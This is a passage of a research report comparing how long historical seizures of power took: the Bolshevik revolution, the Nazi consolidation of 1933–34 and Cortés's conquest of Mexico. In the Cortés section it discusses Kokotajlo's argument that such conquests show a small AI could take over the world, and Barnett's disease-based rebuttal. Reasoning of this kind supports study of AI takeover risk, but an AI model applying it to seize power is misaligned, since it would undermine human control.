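| Fourteen years | The Bolsheviks form a separate faction, 1903 | The ministers' arrest | How long did the organisation take to build? |
| Five years | The ministers' arrest | The fall of Vladivostok, 1922 | How long did the Bolsheviks take to secure power? |

Reference works tend to date the revolution to a day or two. EBSCO's *Bolsheviks Mount the October Revolution*, for example, gives 6–7 November, New Style. Trotsky, who chaired the Petrograd Soviet at the time, writes in *The October Insurrection*, a chapter of his history of the revolution, that the final stage took exactly 24 hours, the more decisive part of the operation five or six days, and the whole manoeuvre more than two weeks.

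Execution time depends on when the government could no longer mistake the MRC's behaviour for ordinary politics. On 22 October the MRC claimed absolute control over the garrison, which no government could regard as routine. Counting from then, execution took nearly four days. But the MRC withdrew the claim late on the 23rd, according to the socialist website Counterfire, so it is also reasonable to count from the 24th.

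Preparation took two weeks if it began with the vote, or six if it began with Lenin's September letters. Even six weeks is shorter than the four or five months typical of the coups timed earlier in this report. The Bolsheviks could move quickly because they already had a mass party, newspapers and majorities in the main soviets. They had built most of that strength in the eight months after the Tsar fell, without knowing when or how they would use it.

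The fourteen years from 1903 to 1917 show how long it took to build a revolutionary party, but they are a poor measure of how long the seizure was prepared. Nobody could have been plotting against the Provisional Government before it was formed in March 1917. Trotsky, who led the seizure, can hardly have been carrying out a fourteen-year Bolshevik plan, because he was not on Lenin's side for most of that period. *Leninism or Trotskyism* (1925), a Communist polemic against Trotsky, describes Lenin's faction as fighting him on every important question from 1903.

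The end of consolidation is the hardest to date. Kerensky's attempt to retake Petrograd failed within a week. In Moscow the fighting continued on and off for eight days, although one Bolshevik commander estimated that the Bolsheviks outnumbered their opponents ten to one. The Bolsheviks let the election for the Constituent Assembly go ahead, lost it to the Socialist Revolutionaries (SRs), a party with strong peasant support, and closed the assembly after a single sitting. By then they had held the capital for ten weeks, but most of the civil war was still to come. Their opponents' last large army in European Russia left Crimea in November 1920, so three years is as defensible an estimate as five. New World Encyclopedia's *Russian Revolution of 1917* puts the end later, at 16 June 1923.

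### Did the Bolsheviks plan the rising or respond to Kerensky?

Alexander Rabinowitch, a historian who spent most of his career on this question, describes two older schools of thought in Jacobin's *How the Bolsheviks Won* (2017). Soviet historians saw a popular rising that Lenin directed brilliantly, while Western historians most often saw a well-executed coup by a small conspiratorial party with little popular support. The two schools disagreed about popular support, but both assumed that a disciplined party carried out Lenin's plan.

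The Italian writer Curzio Malaparte, who visited Russia in 1929, took an extreme view of how much planning mattered. In *The Bolshevik Coup d'Etat and Trotsky's Tactics of Insurrection, 1917*, a chapter from his 1931 book on coups, he credits the victory to about a thousand picked men who had rehearsed in the city for ten days. He gives little weight to the country's political condition, and he thinks no other European statesman would have done better in Kerensky's place.

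Trotsky called Malaparte's account an absurdity and said that Malaparte had misunderstood what little he had picked up second-hand. In Trotsky's version, the garrison had already gone over to the Soviet, so small detachments could occupy buildings that almost nobody was willing to defend. He also admitted to a good deal of muddle, which makes Malaparte's claim that the force had rehearsed for ten days seem doubtful. The Bolsheviks assigned someone to watch the government only on the 24th, and Kerensky drove out of the city unhindered the next morning. They then took so long to surround the Winter Palace that its defenders had time to bring in reinforcements.

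Rabinowitch (2010) goes further and doubts that there was much of a plan for a rising. After the vote of 10 October, local Bolshevik leaders looked into an immediate attack and concluded that the party was not technically ready and that workers and soldiers would probably not answer a call to rise before the coming national Congress of Soviets. They decided instead to undermine the government peacefully, justify each step as defence of the soviets, and let the Congress remove the government. In his account, the direct assault Lenin wanted became feasible only after Kerensky attacked on the 24th and the MRC repelled him. Even then, it began only when Lenin came to headquarters and insisted.

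Trotsky's history is somewhere between the two. In *The Art of Insurrection*, he writes that the party "consciously prepared" the October rising, unlike the one in February. But he also says that the day and hour depended on how the conflict developed, and that an attacker nearly always has an interest in appearing to be on the defensive. He was not a neutral witness. He wrote in exile, while Stalin's historians were playing down his part in the revolution, and he had reason to present October as both skilfully led and popular.

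His account and Rabinowitch's are easier to reconcile than they look. The MRC was taking over the garrison regiment by regiment, and no government could have tolerated that for long. The Bolsheviks could therefore be fairly sure that Kerensky would react, and could prepare for it, without knowing or choosing the date. Rabinowitch is more convincing about how divided the leaders were. On the evening of the 24th Lenin was still writing to demand action, which would have been odd if a timetable had existed.

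Trotsky and Rabinowitch disagree about whether the party could have won earlier. Trotsky thinks it could have hoped to take power and keep it from mid-September. Rabinowitch thinks an attempt then would have ended in a worse defeat than July's. Neither view can be tested, but the party's own soundings support Rabinowitch's. If soldiers were reluctant to rise for the Bolsheviks alone in mid-October, they were probably no keener a month earlier.

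### How far ahead did Lenin see?

In a lecture to young workers in Zurich on 9 January 1917, Lenin, then 46, said that "we of the older generation may not live to see the decisive battles" of the coming revolution. The Tsar abdicated 52 days later, and before the end of October Lenin was head of the Russian government.

Lenin's remark is weaker evidence than it first appears, because he was talking about a revolution across Europe, not in Russia in particular. In the same lecture he called Europe "pregnant with revolution" and predicted risings in the coming years. Older speakers also often end a speech by telling a young audience that they will finish the job. Still, if Lenin had expected to be running Russia within ten months, he would probably have put it differently.

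Lenin's conduct after his return in April is better evidence. He first called for an immediate second revolution, then accepted that it would have to wait. After the July Days he gave up on the soviets and wanted the party to prepare its own uprising. After Kornilov's defeat he briefly conceded that the soviets might take power peacefully, but by mid-September he wanted an armed uprising without delay. Each change was a response to a recent event, and none of his plans lasted more than about three months.

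Some of his predictions also failed. He thought Moscow might be the best place to start because there was "nobody to fight" there. He believed that revolutions in more advanced countries would follow Russia's and that Soviet Russia could not survive without them. No lasting socialist government appeared in western Europe, but his regime survived. According to Rabinowitch, the Bolsheviks had not worked out how they would govern.

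Lenin therefore pursued a goal for decades but planned only weeks or, at most, a few months ahead. The party he had spent years building was useful because it was already there when an opportunity arose that he had not predicted.

### What did waiting for the Congress of Soviets cost?

The Congress was due to open on 20 October and decide what should replace the government. Lenin wanted to seize power before it met. At the start of the month, he wrote that waiting for the Congress was "a childish toying with formalities" and a betrayal of the revolution.

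The Bolsheviks waited about six weeks after Lenin's first letter, and by waiting they lost any hope of surprise. Lev Kamenev, one of the two who had voted against Lenin, was so alarmed that he all but disclosed the decision in a newspaper. Working through the Soviet was also slow. The resolution to create the MRC dates from 9 October, but according to Trotsky nobody put it into effect until the 20th. The memoirist Nikolai Sukhanov believed that 500 good soldiers could have captured the whole headquarters on the 23rd or during the following night. Trotsky replies that the government did not have 500 good soldiers. He may be right, but the Bolsheviks were relying on the government being that weak.

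Acting through the Soviet instead of the party took the Bolsheviks longer, but it won them the garrison. Trotsky wrote, "What was gained in mass was lost in speed." Even in Moscow, where 90 per cent of the troops had voted Bolshevik in September, party delegates doubted that soldiers would come out if the party called them, though they thought all of them might come out for the Soviet. Reports from Petrograd were similar.

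The final stage was fast. By October most of the soldiers had already chosen a side, and the final attack needed 25,000 to 30,000 people at most. In February, when nobody knew which side the soldiers would take, the struggle for Petrograd had lasted five days. As in Singh's account of coups, the contest was mainly over whom the soldiers would follow. The encyclopedia entry *October Revolution* concludes that the MRC had in practice disarmed the government without firing a shot.

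The moderate socialists who ran the soviets' national executive unintentionally helped the Bolsheviks by postponing the Congress from 20 to 25 October. The MRC had barely started its work on the garrison by 20 October, and did most of it during the five extra days.

Lenin also had a reason not to wait for the delegates to meet. Most of them wanted a government of all the socialist parties, in which the moderates would have had a real say. He attacked hours before the opening session and presented them with a government that had already fallen. The Mensheviks, the Bolsheviks' moderate Marxist rivals, walked out with the SRs in protest. Even the Left SRs, the Bolsheviks' closest allies, at first refused to join the new cabinet, so all its members were Bolsheviks.

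## How did the Nazis turn one appointment into a dictatorship in eighteen months?

Adolf Hitler began his takeover from inside the government, whereas the Bolsheviks overthrew one and then had to work out how to rule. On 30 January 1933 President Paul von Hindenburg lawfully appointed him chancellor of Germany. Over the next 549 days Hitler used each power he gained to obtain the next, until nobody could legally dismiss him. This is one of the clearest historical examples of a staged takeover.

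Hitler had limited power when he became chancellor. Germany's Weimar constitution of 1919 let the president dismiss the chancellor, command the armed forces and issue emergency decrees. The Nazis and their conservative partners, the German National People's Party (DNVP), had no majority in the Reichstag, the parliament. Only two other members of the cabinet were Nazis, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *How Hitler Created A Dictatorship in 53 Days*, and Franz von Papen, the former chancellor who had helped arrange the appointment, believed he could manipulate Hitler. But one of the two Nazis, Hermann Göring, took charge of the police in Prussia, where about three in five Germans lived.

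### The stages, from the Fire Decree to the presidency

Days in this table count from the appointment.

| Stage | Day | Power it used | Power it added | Who could still have stopped Hitler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichstag Fire Decree, 28 February 1933 | 29 | The president's emergency powers | Detention without trial, censorship, a right to take over state governments | Hindenburg, the army, conservative ministers, the states, the Reichstag |
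| Reichstag election, 5 March | 34 | The police, state radio and Nazi stormtroopers | A narrow majority with the DNVP | Hindenburg, the army, conservative ministers, the states, the Catholic parties |
| Takeover of the remaining states, 5–9 March | 34–38 | The Fire Decree and the stormtroopers | Police forces throughout Germany | Hindenburg, the army, conservative ministers, the Catholic parties |
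| Enabling Act, 23 March | 52 | A two-thirds vote of the Reichstag | Power to make laws without parliament | Hindenburg, the army |
| Destruction of the unions, 2 May | 92 | Stormtroopers and police | Control of organised labour | Hindenburg, the army |
| End of rival parties, 22 June–14 July | 143–165 | Arrests, threats and the Enabling Act | A legal monopoly for the Nazi party | Hindenburg, the army |
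| Purge, 30 June–2 July 1934 | 516–518 | The SS, with the army's help | Safety from the stormtroopers' leaders, and the generals' goodwill | Hindenburg, the army |
| Merging of the presidency and chancellorship, 2 August | 549 | The Enabling Act and the army's consent | Supreme command, and no superior | The army |

Until he died, Hindenburg could have dismissed Hitler, and the army would probably have obeyed Hindenburg, at least in 1933. Most of the other obstacles disappeared in the first two months.

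On 4 February, Hitler's cabinet restricted the press and let police ban political meetings, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Reichstag Fire Plunges Germany into Virtual Martial Law*. On the night of 27 February, an arsonist burned out the Reichstag's chamber. The government blamed a Communist plot, and Hindenburg signed a much broader decree the next day. The decree, translated by German History in Documents and Images, suspended personal liberty, free expression, freedom of assembly and the privacy of the post "until further notice". Its second section let the national government take over the powers of any state that failed to keep order. The police used the decree to arrest thousands of Communists in the last days of the election campaign.

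Even so, the Nazis won only 43.9 per cent of the vote. With the DNVP's 8 per cent, they had 340 of the 647 seats, enough to pass ordinary laws but well short of the two-thirds they needed to change the constitution.

The Nazis took over the states within days of the election. Stormtroopers would gather outside a state's government offices, and the national interior minister would then announce that the state could not keep order and appoint a commissioner to run its police. Bavaria was the last, on 9 March. The Nazis did not need to do this in Prussia, because Papen had removed its elected government in July 1932, when he was chancellor.

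### How close was the vote on the Enabling Act?

California State University, Stanislaus' *Nazi Enabling Act* gives the act's two most important articles, which let the government pass laws by itself and let those laws depart from the constitution. Because the act changed the constitution, two-thirds of the deputies had to be present and two-thirds of those present had to vote for it. It passed by 444 votes to 94.

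The 109 absentees included all 81 Communists and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats, most of them in prison, in hiding or abroad. If all 647 deputies had attended and every absentee had voted against the act, the 444 votes in favour would still have been 68.6 per cent, above the two-thirds required, so the arrests alone may not explain why it passed.

The government needed Catholic support to pass the act. The Centre Party and its Bavarian sister party had 92 seats. If both had voted against, the act would have had about 352 votes out of 538, or 65.4 per cent, about seven votes short of the required two-thirds. The Centre alone could have blocked the act only if the 26 missing Social Democrats had also been there to vote against it, because the act would then have had about 371 votes out of 564. The arrests therefore made it harder for the remaining parties to block the act, but they did not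 supply the majority.

The Centre voted in favour after Hitler promised to respect the Church's position. Stormtroopers were in the building, and some Centre deputies feared that voting no would bring violence without stopping Hitler. They may have been right, though a defeat would have forced him either to keep asking Hindenburg for emergency decrees or to break the law openly.

### Why did the last stages take so long?

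After the Enabling Act, the Nazis moved quickly against the trade unions and the other parties. They made 1 May a paid national holiday, which the unions welcomed, and occupied the unions' offices the next morning. The government banned the Social Democrats on 22 June. The other parties, including the DNVP, dissolved themselves under pressure, and on 14 July a new law made the Nazi party the only legal one.

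Almost a year passed before the next decisive stage, because the remaining rivals were armed. The stormtroopers, or SA, had grown to several million men, and their leader, Ernst Röhm, wanted them to absorb the regular army, which the Treaty of Versailles limited to 100,000. The generals would not accept this. Hindenburg's health was visibly failing, and Hitler needed the generals' support to succeed him.

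Between 30 June and 2 July 1934 the SS, the party's smaller and more disciplined force, killed Röhm and other SA leaders, along with conservative critics and a former chancellor, General Kurt von Schleicher. Historians have identified at least 85 victims. The army supplied weapons and transport, and did not protest at Schleicher's murder. On 3 July the cabinet passed a law declaring the killings legal.

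A month later Hindenburg was dying, and on 1 August the cabinet passed a law to merge his office with Hitler's. It took effect when he died the next morning, and soldiers swore an oath to Hitler personally the same day. The law broke even the Enabling Act, which had stated that the president's rights "remain unaffected". In a plebiscite on 19 August, about 90 per cent of the valid votes approved the merger, which was already in force. The army could still have removed Hitler by force, as some of its officers tried to do in July 1944.

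### 53 days, 549 days or eight years of preparation?

The historian Timothy Ryback has popularised a much shorter figure than 549 days. Political Wire's *How Hitler Dismantled a Democracy in 53 Days* (2025) quotes his count, which he gives to the minute. From Hitler's appointment to the Enabling Act, the total is 52 or 53 days, depending on whether the first day counts.

Ryback's period is a reasonable measure of execution time, although it includes four weeks in which Hitler did little that earlier chancellors had not done. The Fire Decree is a better candidate for the first open move, and counting from there gives 23 days. Consolidation took far longer than either period. Another 497 days passed between the Enabling Act and Hindenburg's death, and during that time a president with enough will and a loyal army could have ended the takeover.

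It is harder to say how long the Nazis spent preparing. Hitler first tried to take power by force on the evening of 8 November 1923, when he and armed followers burst into a Munich beer hall and took Bavaria's leaders captive, hoping to march on Berlin. The captives repudiated him once he let them go, and around midday on the 9th police fired on his column and scattered it. The putsch lasted about 16 hours, a normal length for a coup. A court sentenced Hitler to five years in prison, but he served less than nine months of the sentence.

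Hitler then changed his method. He refounded the party in February 1925 and had it compete in elections while its stormtroopers fought opponents in the streets. In September 1930 he told Germany's supreme court how he meant to end the republic, and when the judge asked whether he would use only constitutional means, he answered "Jawohl!", according to *53 Days*, Labyrinth Books' description of Ryback's latest book.

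For years this method achieved very little. The Nazis won 2.6 per cent of the vote in May 1928. The Depression then ruined the governing parties' reputations, and by July 1932 the Nazi share was 37 per cent, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Takeover*, a review of an earlier book by Ryback. In November it fell to 33 per cent. Hitler became chancellor after bargaining with the president's circle. Ryback divides this bargaining into three rounds, in August 1932, November 1932 and January 1933. A review in The New York Review of Books objects that the talks that made his appointment possible had already taken place in spring 1932, when Schleicher tried to use Hitler's popularity to make the constitution more authoritarian.

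Preparation took eight years if counted from the refounding of the party, or six to ten months if counted from the bargaining. The longer count is easier to defend here than for Lenin, because Hitler was trying to destroy the Weimar Republic for all eight years, while Lenin's target did not exist until a few months before he seized it. But the longer count measures Hitler's persistence, since in 1928 he could not have known that a depression would multiply his vote or that Hindenburg's advisers would need him.

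### Did Hitler plan the sequence or improvise it?

Historians have disagreed since at least the 1960s about how deliberate the takeover was. Karl Dietrich Bracher, who published a large study of it in 1960, stressed how deliberately Hitler used legal means to destroy the legal order. A few years later, Hans Mommsen argued that Nazi leaders had genuinely feared a Communist rising on the night of the Reichstag fire and had improvised the decree in response.

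There is good evidence that the Nazis planned some of the stages in advance. Hitler had proposed an enabling act in the negotiations of November 1932, four months before he got one. According to Washington Monthly's review of Ryback's book, Hitler rejected his coalition partner's demand for an immediate ban on the Communists because he wanted to campaign against them as a threat in March. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, wrote in his diary on 17 April about the plan to occupy the union offices, 15 days before the Nazis carried it out.

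The purge, by contrast, seems not to have been planned from the start, because Hitler brought Röhm into the cabinet in December 1933, seven months before having him shot.

Much of the dispute concerns who started the fire. Police caught Marinus van der Lubbe, a 24-year-old Dutch stonemason with a Communist past, inside the burning building. Most historians blamed the Nazis until the 1960s, according to *The Reichstag fire in West German historiography*, a master's thesis. Then Fritz Tobias, a West German civil servant, persuaded most of them that van der Lubbe had acted alone.

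Hett (2015), in *This Story Is about Something Fundamental*, questions that consensus by examining the motives behind it. In an account published by New Historian (2015), he traces it to late 1951 or early 1952, when the interior ministry of Lower Saxony ordered Tobias to research the fire in order to defend Walter Zirpins, a police official who had served in the Nazis' political police. That motive is a good reason to recheck Tobias's evidence, but it doesn't make his conclusion false.

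A lone arsonist still seems the likelier explanation for the Reichstag fire, though it is less certain than it seemed 20 years ago. Richard Evans, a leading historian of Nazi Germany, calls the case for one "overwhelming", as quoted in a critical reply on History News Network. Moorhouse's *The Reichstag Fire* reports that the Berlin historian Sven Felix Kellerhoff found no evidence of Nazi involvement. But DW's *New report casts doubt on Reichstag fire* (2019) describes a 1955 affidavit in which a former stormtrooper swore that he had driven van der Lubbe to the Reichstag. Hitler's biographer Ian Kershaw has become "more open-minded" about the question but thinks nobody has yet established the alternative, according to flyingpenguin's *Scientific Discovery Forces Historians to Rethink 1933 Reichstag Fire*.

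Who burned the Reichstag is hotly disputed, but neither answer requires the Nazis to have had an eighteen-month plan. If they set the fire, they were planning perhaps a few weeks ahead. If they did not, they used a surprise to get their most useful decree in under a day. Where there is evidence of how far ahead Hitler's circle planned a particular stage, the lead time was between two weeks and four months, which is close to Lenin's range.

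### How long do elected leaders usually take?

Hitler led the largest party and used a lawful office to dismantle a democracy, so elected leaders who have done something similar are a better comparison than generals, even though Germans never elected him chancellor. The main data come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that asks experts to rate countries and combines their ratings into scores from 0 to 1. It calls a substantial fall in a country's score an episode of autocratization. The V-Dem Institute counts 99 such episodes that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023, and describes the recent ones as often gradual and driven mainly by elected leaders.

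*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that the United States fell by about 0.22 points between 2023 and 2025, mostly in the final year. A fall of that size took Viktor Orbán over four years in Hungary, Aleksandar Vučić eight in Serbia, and Narendra Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey about ten each.

Their list of the ten largest current declines that followed a period of stability gives another rough measure. The declines had lasted a median of six years by 2025, excluding Kuwait, where an unelected emir suspended parliament, and Peru, which has had seven presidents since its decline began. None had finished, so the complete episodes will be longer, but a list of the largest declines probably favours long ones.

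These figures also understate how quickly Germany became a dictatorship. Nord and colleagues date Hungary's slide into "electoral autocracy" to 2018, eight years after Orbán took office, but opposition parties can still run in an electoral autocracy. Hitler had banned or dissolved every opposition party within six months of taking office.

Venezuela is the usual example of a slow decline. *Disruption or Erosion?*, a study based on V-Dem's episodes, separates declines of up to five years from longer ones and uses Venezuela under Hugo Chávez as a model of the longer type. Chávez took office in February 1999 and had a new constitution that year. He expanded the supreme court and filled it with supporters in 2004, and abolished presidential term limits in 2009. The opposition still won a two-thirds majority in the legislature in December 2015, almost 17 years after he took office and more than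 two years after his death. His successor, Nicolás Maduro, sidelined that legislature in 2017 by creating a rival assembly. Hitler's Germany, by contrast, held its last election with competing parties 34 days after his appointment.

Part of the difference is what leaders attack first. *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022) studied 69 episodes between 1900 and 2021 and found that oversight by parliaments and courts usually weakens first, followed by the media and civil society, and elections last. Leaders who leave elections until last can be voted out, as in Poland, where the Law and Justice party began weakening democratic institutions in 2015 and lost power after the 2023 election. Hitler started with the press and public meetings, held one election that was already unfair, and never allowed another contested one.

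Hitler could do this because he had his own paramilitary force. Nord and colleagues find only six countries since 2000 with a larger one-year fall than the American one, and military coups caused five of those falls. Hitler didn't command the army in 1933, but he had roughly 400,000 stormtroopers when he took office, about four times as many men as the army.

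## How did Cortés defeat the Aztec Empire in thirty months?

Hernán Cortés started with far less than Hitler did. He landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men and held no office there. In August 1521 he captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, with an army of more than 150,000, nearly all from Mexico. The conquest appeals to people who write about AI takeover because a few outsiders seem to have beaten a large society quickly. Historians dispute both how much the outsiders did and how long the conquest took.

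The Aztec Empire was an alliance of three cities, Tenochtitlan, Texcoco and Tlacopan, which collected tribute from several million people in central Mexico. Tenochtitlan, the strongest, stood on an island in a lake and had perhaps 200,000 inhabitants. The alliance left most local rulers in place, so its power depended on those rulers believing that nobody could defeat it. Some neighbours had never submitted, most importantly Tlaxcala, a state to the east that was at war with the Aztecs when Cortés arrived.

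### Which steps did Cortés plan?

The governor of Cuba, Diego Velázquez, had chosen Cortés to explore the Mexican coast but then changed his mind. Cortés sailed anyway, so he risked arrest unless he came back with something impressive.

| Date | What happened | Planned or not? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 1519 | Cortés leaves Cuba | Planned, though probably not yet as an attack on the Aztecs |
| June 1519 | He allies with the Totonacs, coastal subjects of the Aztecs | An opportunity he found on arrival |
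| September 1519 | He allies with Tlaxcala after 18 days of fighting | He wanted the alliance but not the fighting |
| October 1519 | His forces massacre people in Cholula, a city that paid tribute to the Aztecs | Disputed |
| 8 November 1519 | He enters Tenochtitlan | Planned |
| 27 May 1520 | He defeats Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Velázquez has sent to stop him | Recovery |
| 30 June 1520 | The Aztecs drive him out of Tenochtitlan | Disaster |
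| July 1520 | He fights his way back to Tlaxcala | Recovery |
| By 30 October 1520 | He starts building 13 brigantines, small warships for the lake | Planned |
| October–December 1520 | Smallpox spreads through central Mexico | Accident |
| 28 April 1521 | He launches the brigantines | Planned |
| 30 May 1521 | He begins the siege | Planned |
| 30 June 1521 | The defenders rout his forces, and many allies go home | Disaster, though the allies return in July |
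| 13 August 1521 | His men capture the last emperor, Cuauhtémoc, and the city falls | Planned, though he had hoped to take the city intact |

Much of the detail comes from Cortés's own reports to Charles V, king of Spain and Holy Roman Emperor. In the *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, dated October 1520, he recalls an earlier promise to take the Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, dead or alive, or make him Charles's subject. He had sent that promise in July 1519, after hearing about Moctezuma from people in Mexico, so the plan was probably only a few months old then. It may also have been vaguer than he later claimed, since by the time he wrote the second letter he had lost Tenochtitlan and his papers, and he had an illegal expedition to excuse.

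The plan had a clear target but little method. After four of his men confessed to plotting to steal a ship and warn Velázquez, Cortés ran his ships aground so that nobody else could leave. He told his men that the ships were unseaworthy. He then marched inland with 300 infantry and 15 horsemen. The Totonacs had told him that Tlaxcala would welcome an ally against Moctezuma, so he sent four messengers ahead. When none had returned after eight days, he went on. The Tlaxcalans attacked him, and by the time they made peace, he had lost about a fifth of his men and half his horses.

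Cortés claimed that within a week of reaching Tenochtitlan he took Moctezuma hostage and began ruling through him. If so, he gained control about nine months after leaving Cuba and kept it for around six months, long enough to pass the seven-day and one-month tests that political scientists use for coups. But modern scholars doubt that he captured Moctezuma so early, and he may have spent the winter as a guest.

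Narváez landed in spring 1520 with about 900 soldiers. Cortés left a garrison in the capital, marched to the coast with fewer than 300 Spaniards, attacked at night and won over most of the survivors. Meanwhile the garrison's commander, Pedro de Alvarado, massacred Aztec nobles at a religious festival, and the city rose against him. Cortés did not know this when he sent a messenger to the capital to report his victory. The messenger returned twelve days later with news that the garrison was under siege, according to *Cortes Learns of Revolt in Tenochtitlan* (2004), a translated extract from Cortés's second letter.

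Cortés got back to the capital on 24 June and had to fight his way out six days later. Estimates of the Spanish dead range from about 400 to 1,200, and several thousand Tlaxcalans also died or were captured. Moctezuma had died in the fighting, though nobody knows who killed him. Sixteen and a half months after leaving Cuba, Cortés had lost the capital and all his artillery.

Cortés planned his second attempt much more carefully, and it took another thirteen and a half months. An army could reach Tenochtitlan on foot only along narrow causeways, which the defenders could attack from canoes. In his third letter, translated in *Letters of Cortes* (1908), he says he warned the lords of Tlaxcala that nobody could take the city without the brigantines. Carpenters made the parts in Tlaxcala, and porters carried them over the mountains to Texcoco, on the lake's eastern side. Digging a canal there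 to float the finished boats to the lake took more than 8,000 local people a day for fifty days, or over 400,000 days of work.

Work on the boats began at least seven months before the siege. That is longer than the lead time for any single stage of Lenin's or Hitler's takeover for which there is good evidence. Cortés had to plan that far ahead because he could not besiege the city properly until the boats were finished. In *Cortes Begins to Retake Tenochtitlan with Brigantines* (2004), an extract from another translation of the third letter, he calls them "the key of the whole war".

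He was also lucky in his rivals. The governor of Jamaica, Francisco de Garay, had sent several ships to settle the coast further north. Local people defeated one party, storms scattered the others, and about 150 of Garay's men ended up at Cortés's port. Together with Narváez's former soldiers, they helped replace the men Cortés had lost. When he reviewed his troops on 28 April 1521, he counted a little over 900 Spaniards, more than he had brought from Cuba.

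The siege lasted 75 days by Cortés's count. His forces cut off the city's fresh water and then fought their way in street by street. In *Cortes Tries to Take Tenochtitlan* (2004), Cortés says he saw no way to end the war without destroying the city, which he calls "the most beautiful object in the world". Cuauhtémoc, who had become emperor early that year, repeatedly refused to discuss surrender. Tens of thousands of people died of hunger, disease and violence before the crew of a brigantine captured him in his canoe.

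### Kokotajlo's three conquerors

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares Cortés with two contemporaries. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque helped Portugal's king draw up a plan in 1506 to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean, and had largely carried it out by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

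All three had a tiny share of the resources of the societies they attacked, and knew little about those societies at the start. They were often fighting or undermining other Europeans at the same time. Kokotajlo thinks that they had better technology and cunning than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better. He concludes that a small AI taking over the world "in mildly favorable circumstances" is less implausible than people suppose. He was answering the view that an AI would first need more power than the rest of the world combined.

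Kokotajlo uses a thought experiment to argue that Cortés needed cunning as well as technology. Suppose Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He suggests that they would have lacked the Spaniards' experience. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, whereas Moctezuma had never dealt with people like them.

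That may be right, but Cortés's experience can't have been mainly military, because he had apparently never seen combat before 1519. He had spent fifteen years in the Caribbean, watching other Spaniards take control of islands and quarrel over them.

Some military historians also think the technological gap was much larger than Kokotajlo allows. They think guns mattered less than horses, steel and disciplined infantry, which armies in Europe and Asia had used and improved for centuries. A Roman legion might have had a similar advantage if it had crossed the Atlantic. If these historians are right, the conquests in the Americas are weaker evidence that a modest advantage is enough for a takeover.

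Afonso's opponents had gunpowder, and sometimes more cannon than he did. But Portuguese warships were better than any others in the Indian Ocean, and a superior navy is especially useful for seizing ports. His state-backed fleet took seven years to win a chain of harbours, and he was not trying to conquer whole empires, so this was a different kind of takeover from the one in Mexico.

Kokotajlo anticipated the charge that he had picked convenient examples. He predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be a third such conqueror at around the same time, looked for one, and found Afonso, whom he had not heard of until the morning he began writing. That is a fair test of whether Cortés was a fluke, though any search for conquerors is likely to find famous successes.

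Kokotajlo's claim that such conquests are quick also depends on what he counts as conquest. He dates complete Spanish control of Peru to 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. Pizarro captured the emperor quickly, but the emperor's successors were still fighting long after Pizarro died.

### Was smallpox the main cause?

Matthew Barnett, who summarised Kokotajlo's essay for a newsletter on AI alignment, thought that diseases from Europe and Africa had destroyed the American empires, and that Spanish technology and strategy had relatively little to do with it. He pointed out that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies were no better armed than the Incas. Africans, unlike Native Americans, already had some immunity to the diseases that Europeans carried. Barnett therefore thought the lesson for AI risk was about pandemics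 rather than what a small group can do with a slight advantage.

Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso and could not have made enough difference in America. If a region starts out 10,000 times as strong as a small force and disease removes 90 per cent of its strength, a force that takes it over has still beaten an opponent 1,000 times as strong as itself. The conclusion is a little weaker but almost as surprising. He also argued that disease helped mostly by causing disorder, which civil wars and rebellions often cause without any epidemic.

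Barnett answered that a society that loses 90 per cent of its people loses more than 90 per cent of its power, because it also loses its officials, its commanders and the habits that let strangers work together. He thought such a society hardly counted as a civilisation, and that even an Inca expedition might have taken Madrid if 90 per cent of Spaniards had died.

The disagreement is about how much strength a population loses when most of its members die. If losing 90 per cent of its people removes 90 per cent of its power, odds of 10,000 to 1 become 1,000 to 1, as Kokotajlo said. If the same loss removes 99.9 per cent of its power, the odds become 10 to 1, and a well-armed force's victory at those odds is not very remarkable.

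Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew the caveat after reading several histories of the conquests. He thought the population loss by the time of the fighting was closer to half, and that repeated epidemics over the following decades brought it to 90 per cent. A loss of half would be comparable to the Black Death in Europe. He did not believe the Black Death had let small bands of adventurers seize kingdoms, though he admitted that he had not checked.

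The evidence on Mexico mostly supports Kokotajlo. Smallpox probably arrived with Narváez's expedition and reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520, after Cortés had entered the city, lost it and won Tlaxcala as an ally. It killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, in early December. But the Aztecs chose a new emperor within about two months, held the city through most of a long siege and inflicted a serious defeat on the attackers midway through. They could hardly have done this if their chain of command had collapsed.

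The epidemic also struck Cortés's allies, killing one of the leading lords of Tlaxcala. Cortés wrote in his third letter that it killed so many chiefs in Cholula that the survivors asked him to help choose their replacements. The epidemic could still increase Cortés's influence even though it weakened both armies, because most of his own men survived it.

Barnett's case is stronger for Peru. Smallpox seems to have reached the Inca Empire before Pizarro did and killed the emperor and his heir. Two of the emperor's other sons then fought a civil war, and Pizarro met the winner just after it ended.

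Disease therefore can't explain Cortés's speed in his first sixteen and a half months in Mexico. It may well have shortened the siege, since the defenders were ill as well as starving, but nobody can say by how much. Healthy defenders might have held out for months longer or defeated him again.

### Whose conquest was it?

A bigger problem with the ratio in the disease argument is that Cortés had far more allies than Spaniards. *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021), an essay by the historian Matthew Restall on Oxford University Press's blog, puts the Spanish share of the attackers during the siege at less than 1 per cent. Cortés himself put his force near the end at about 900 Spaniards and more than 150,000 allies, which makes the Spanish share 0.6 per cent at most. By Kokotajlo's estimates, the two sides in the final assault were roughly the same size.

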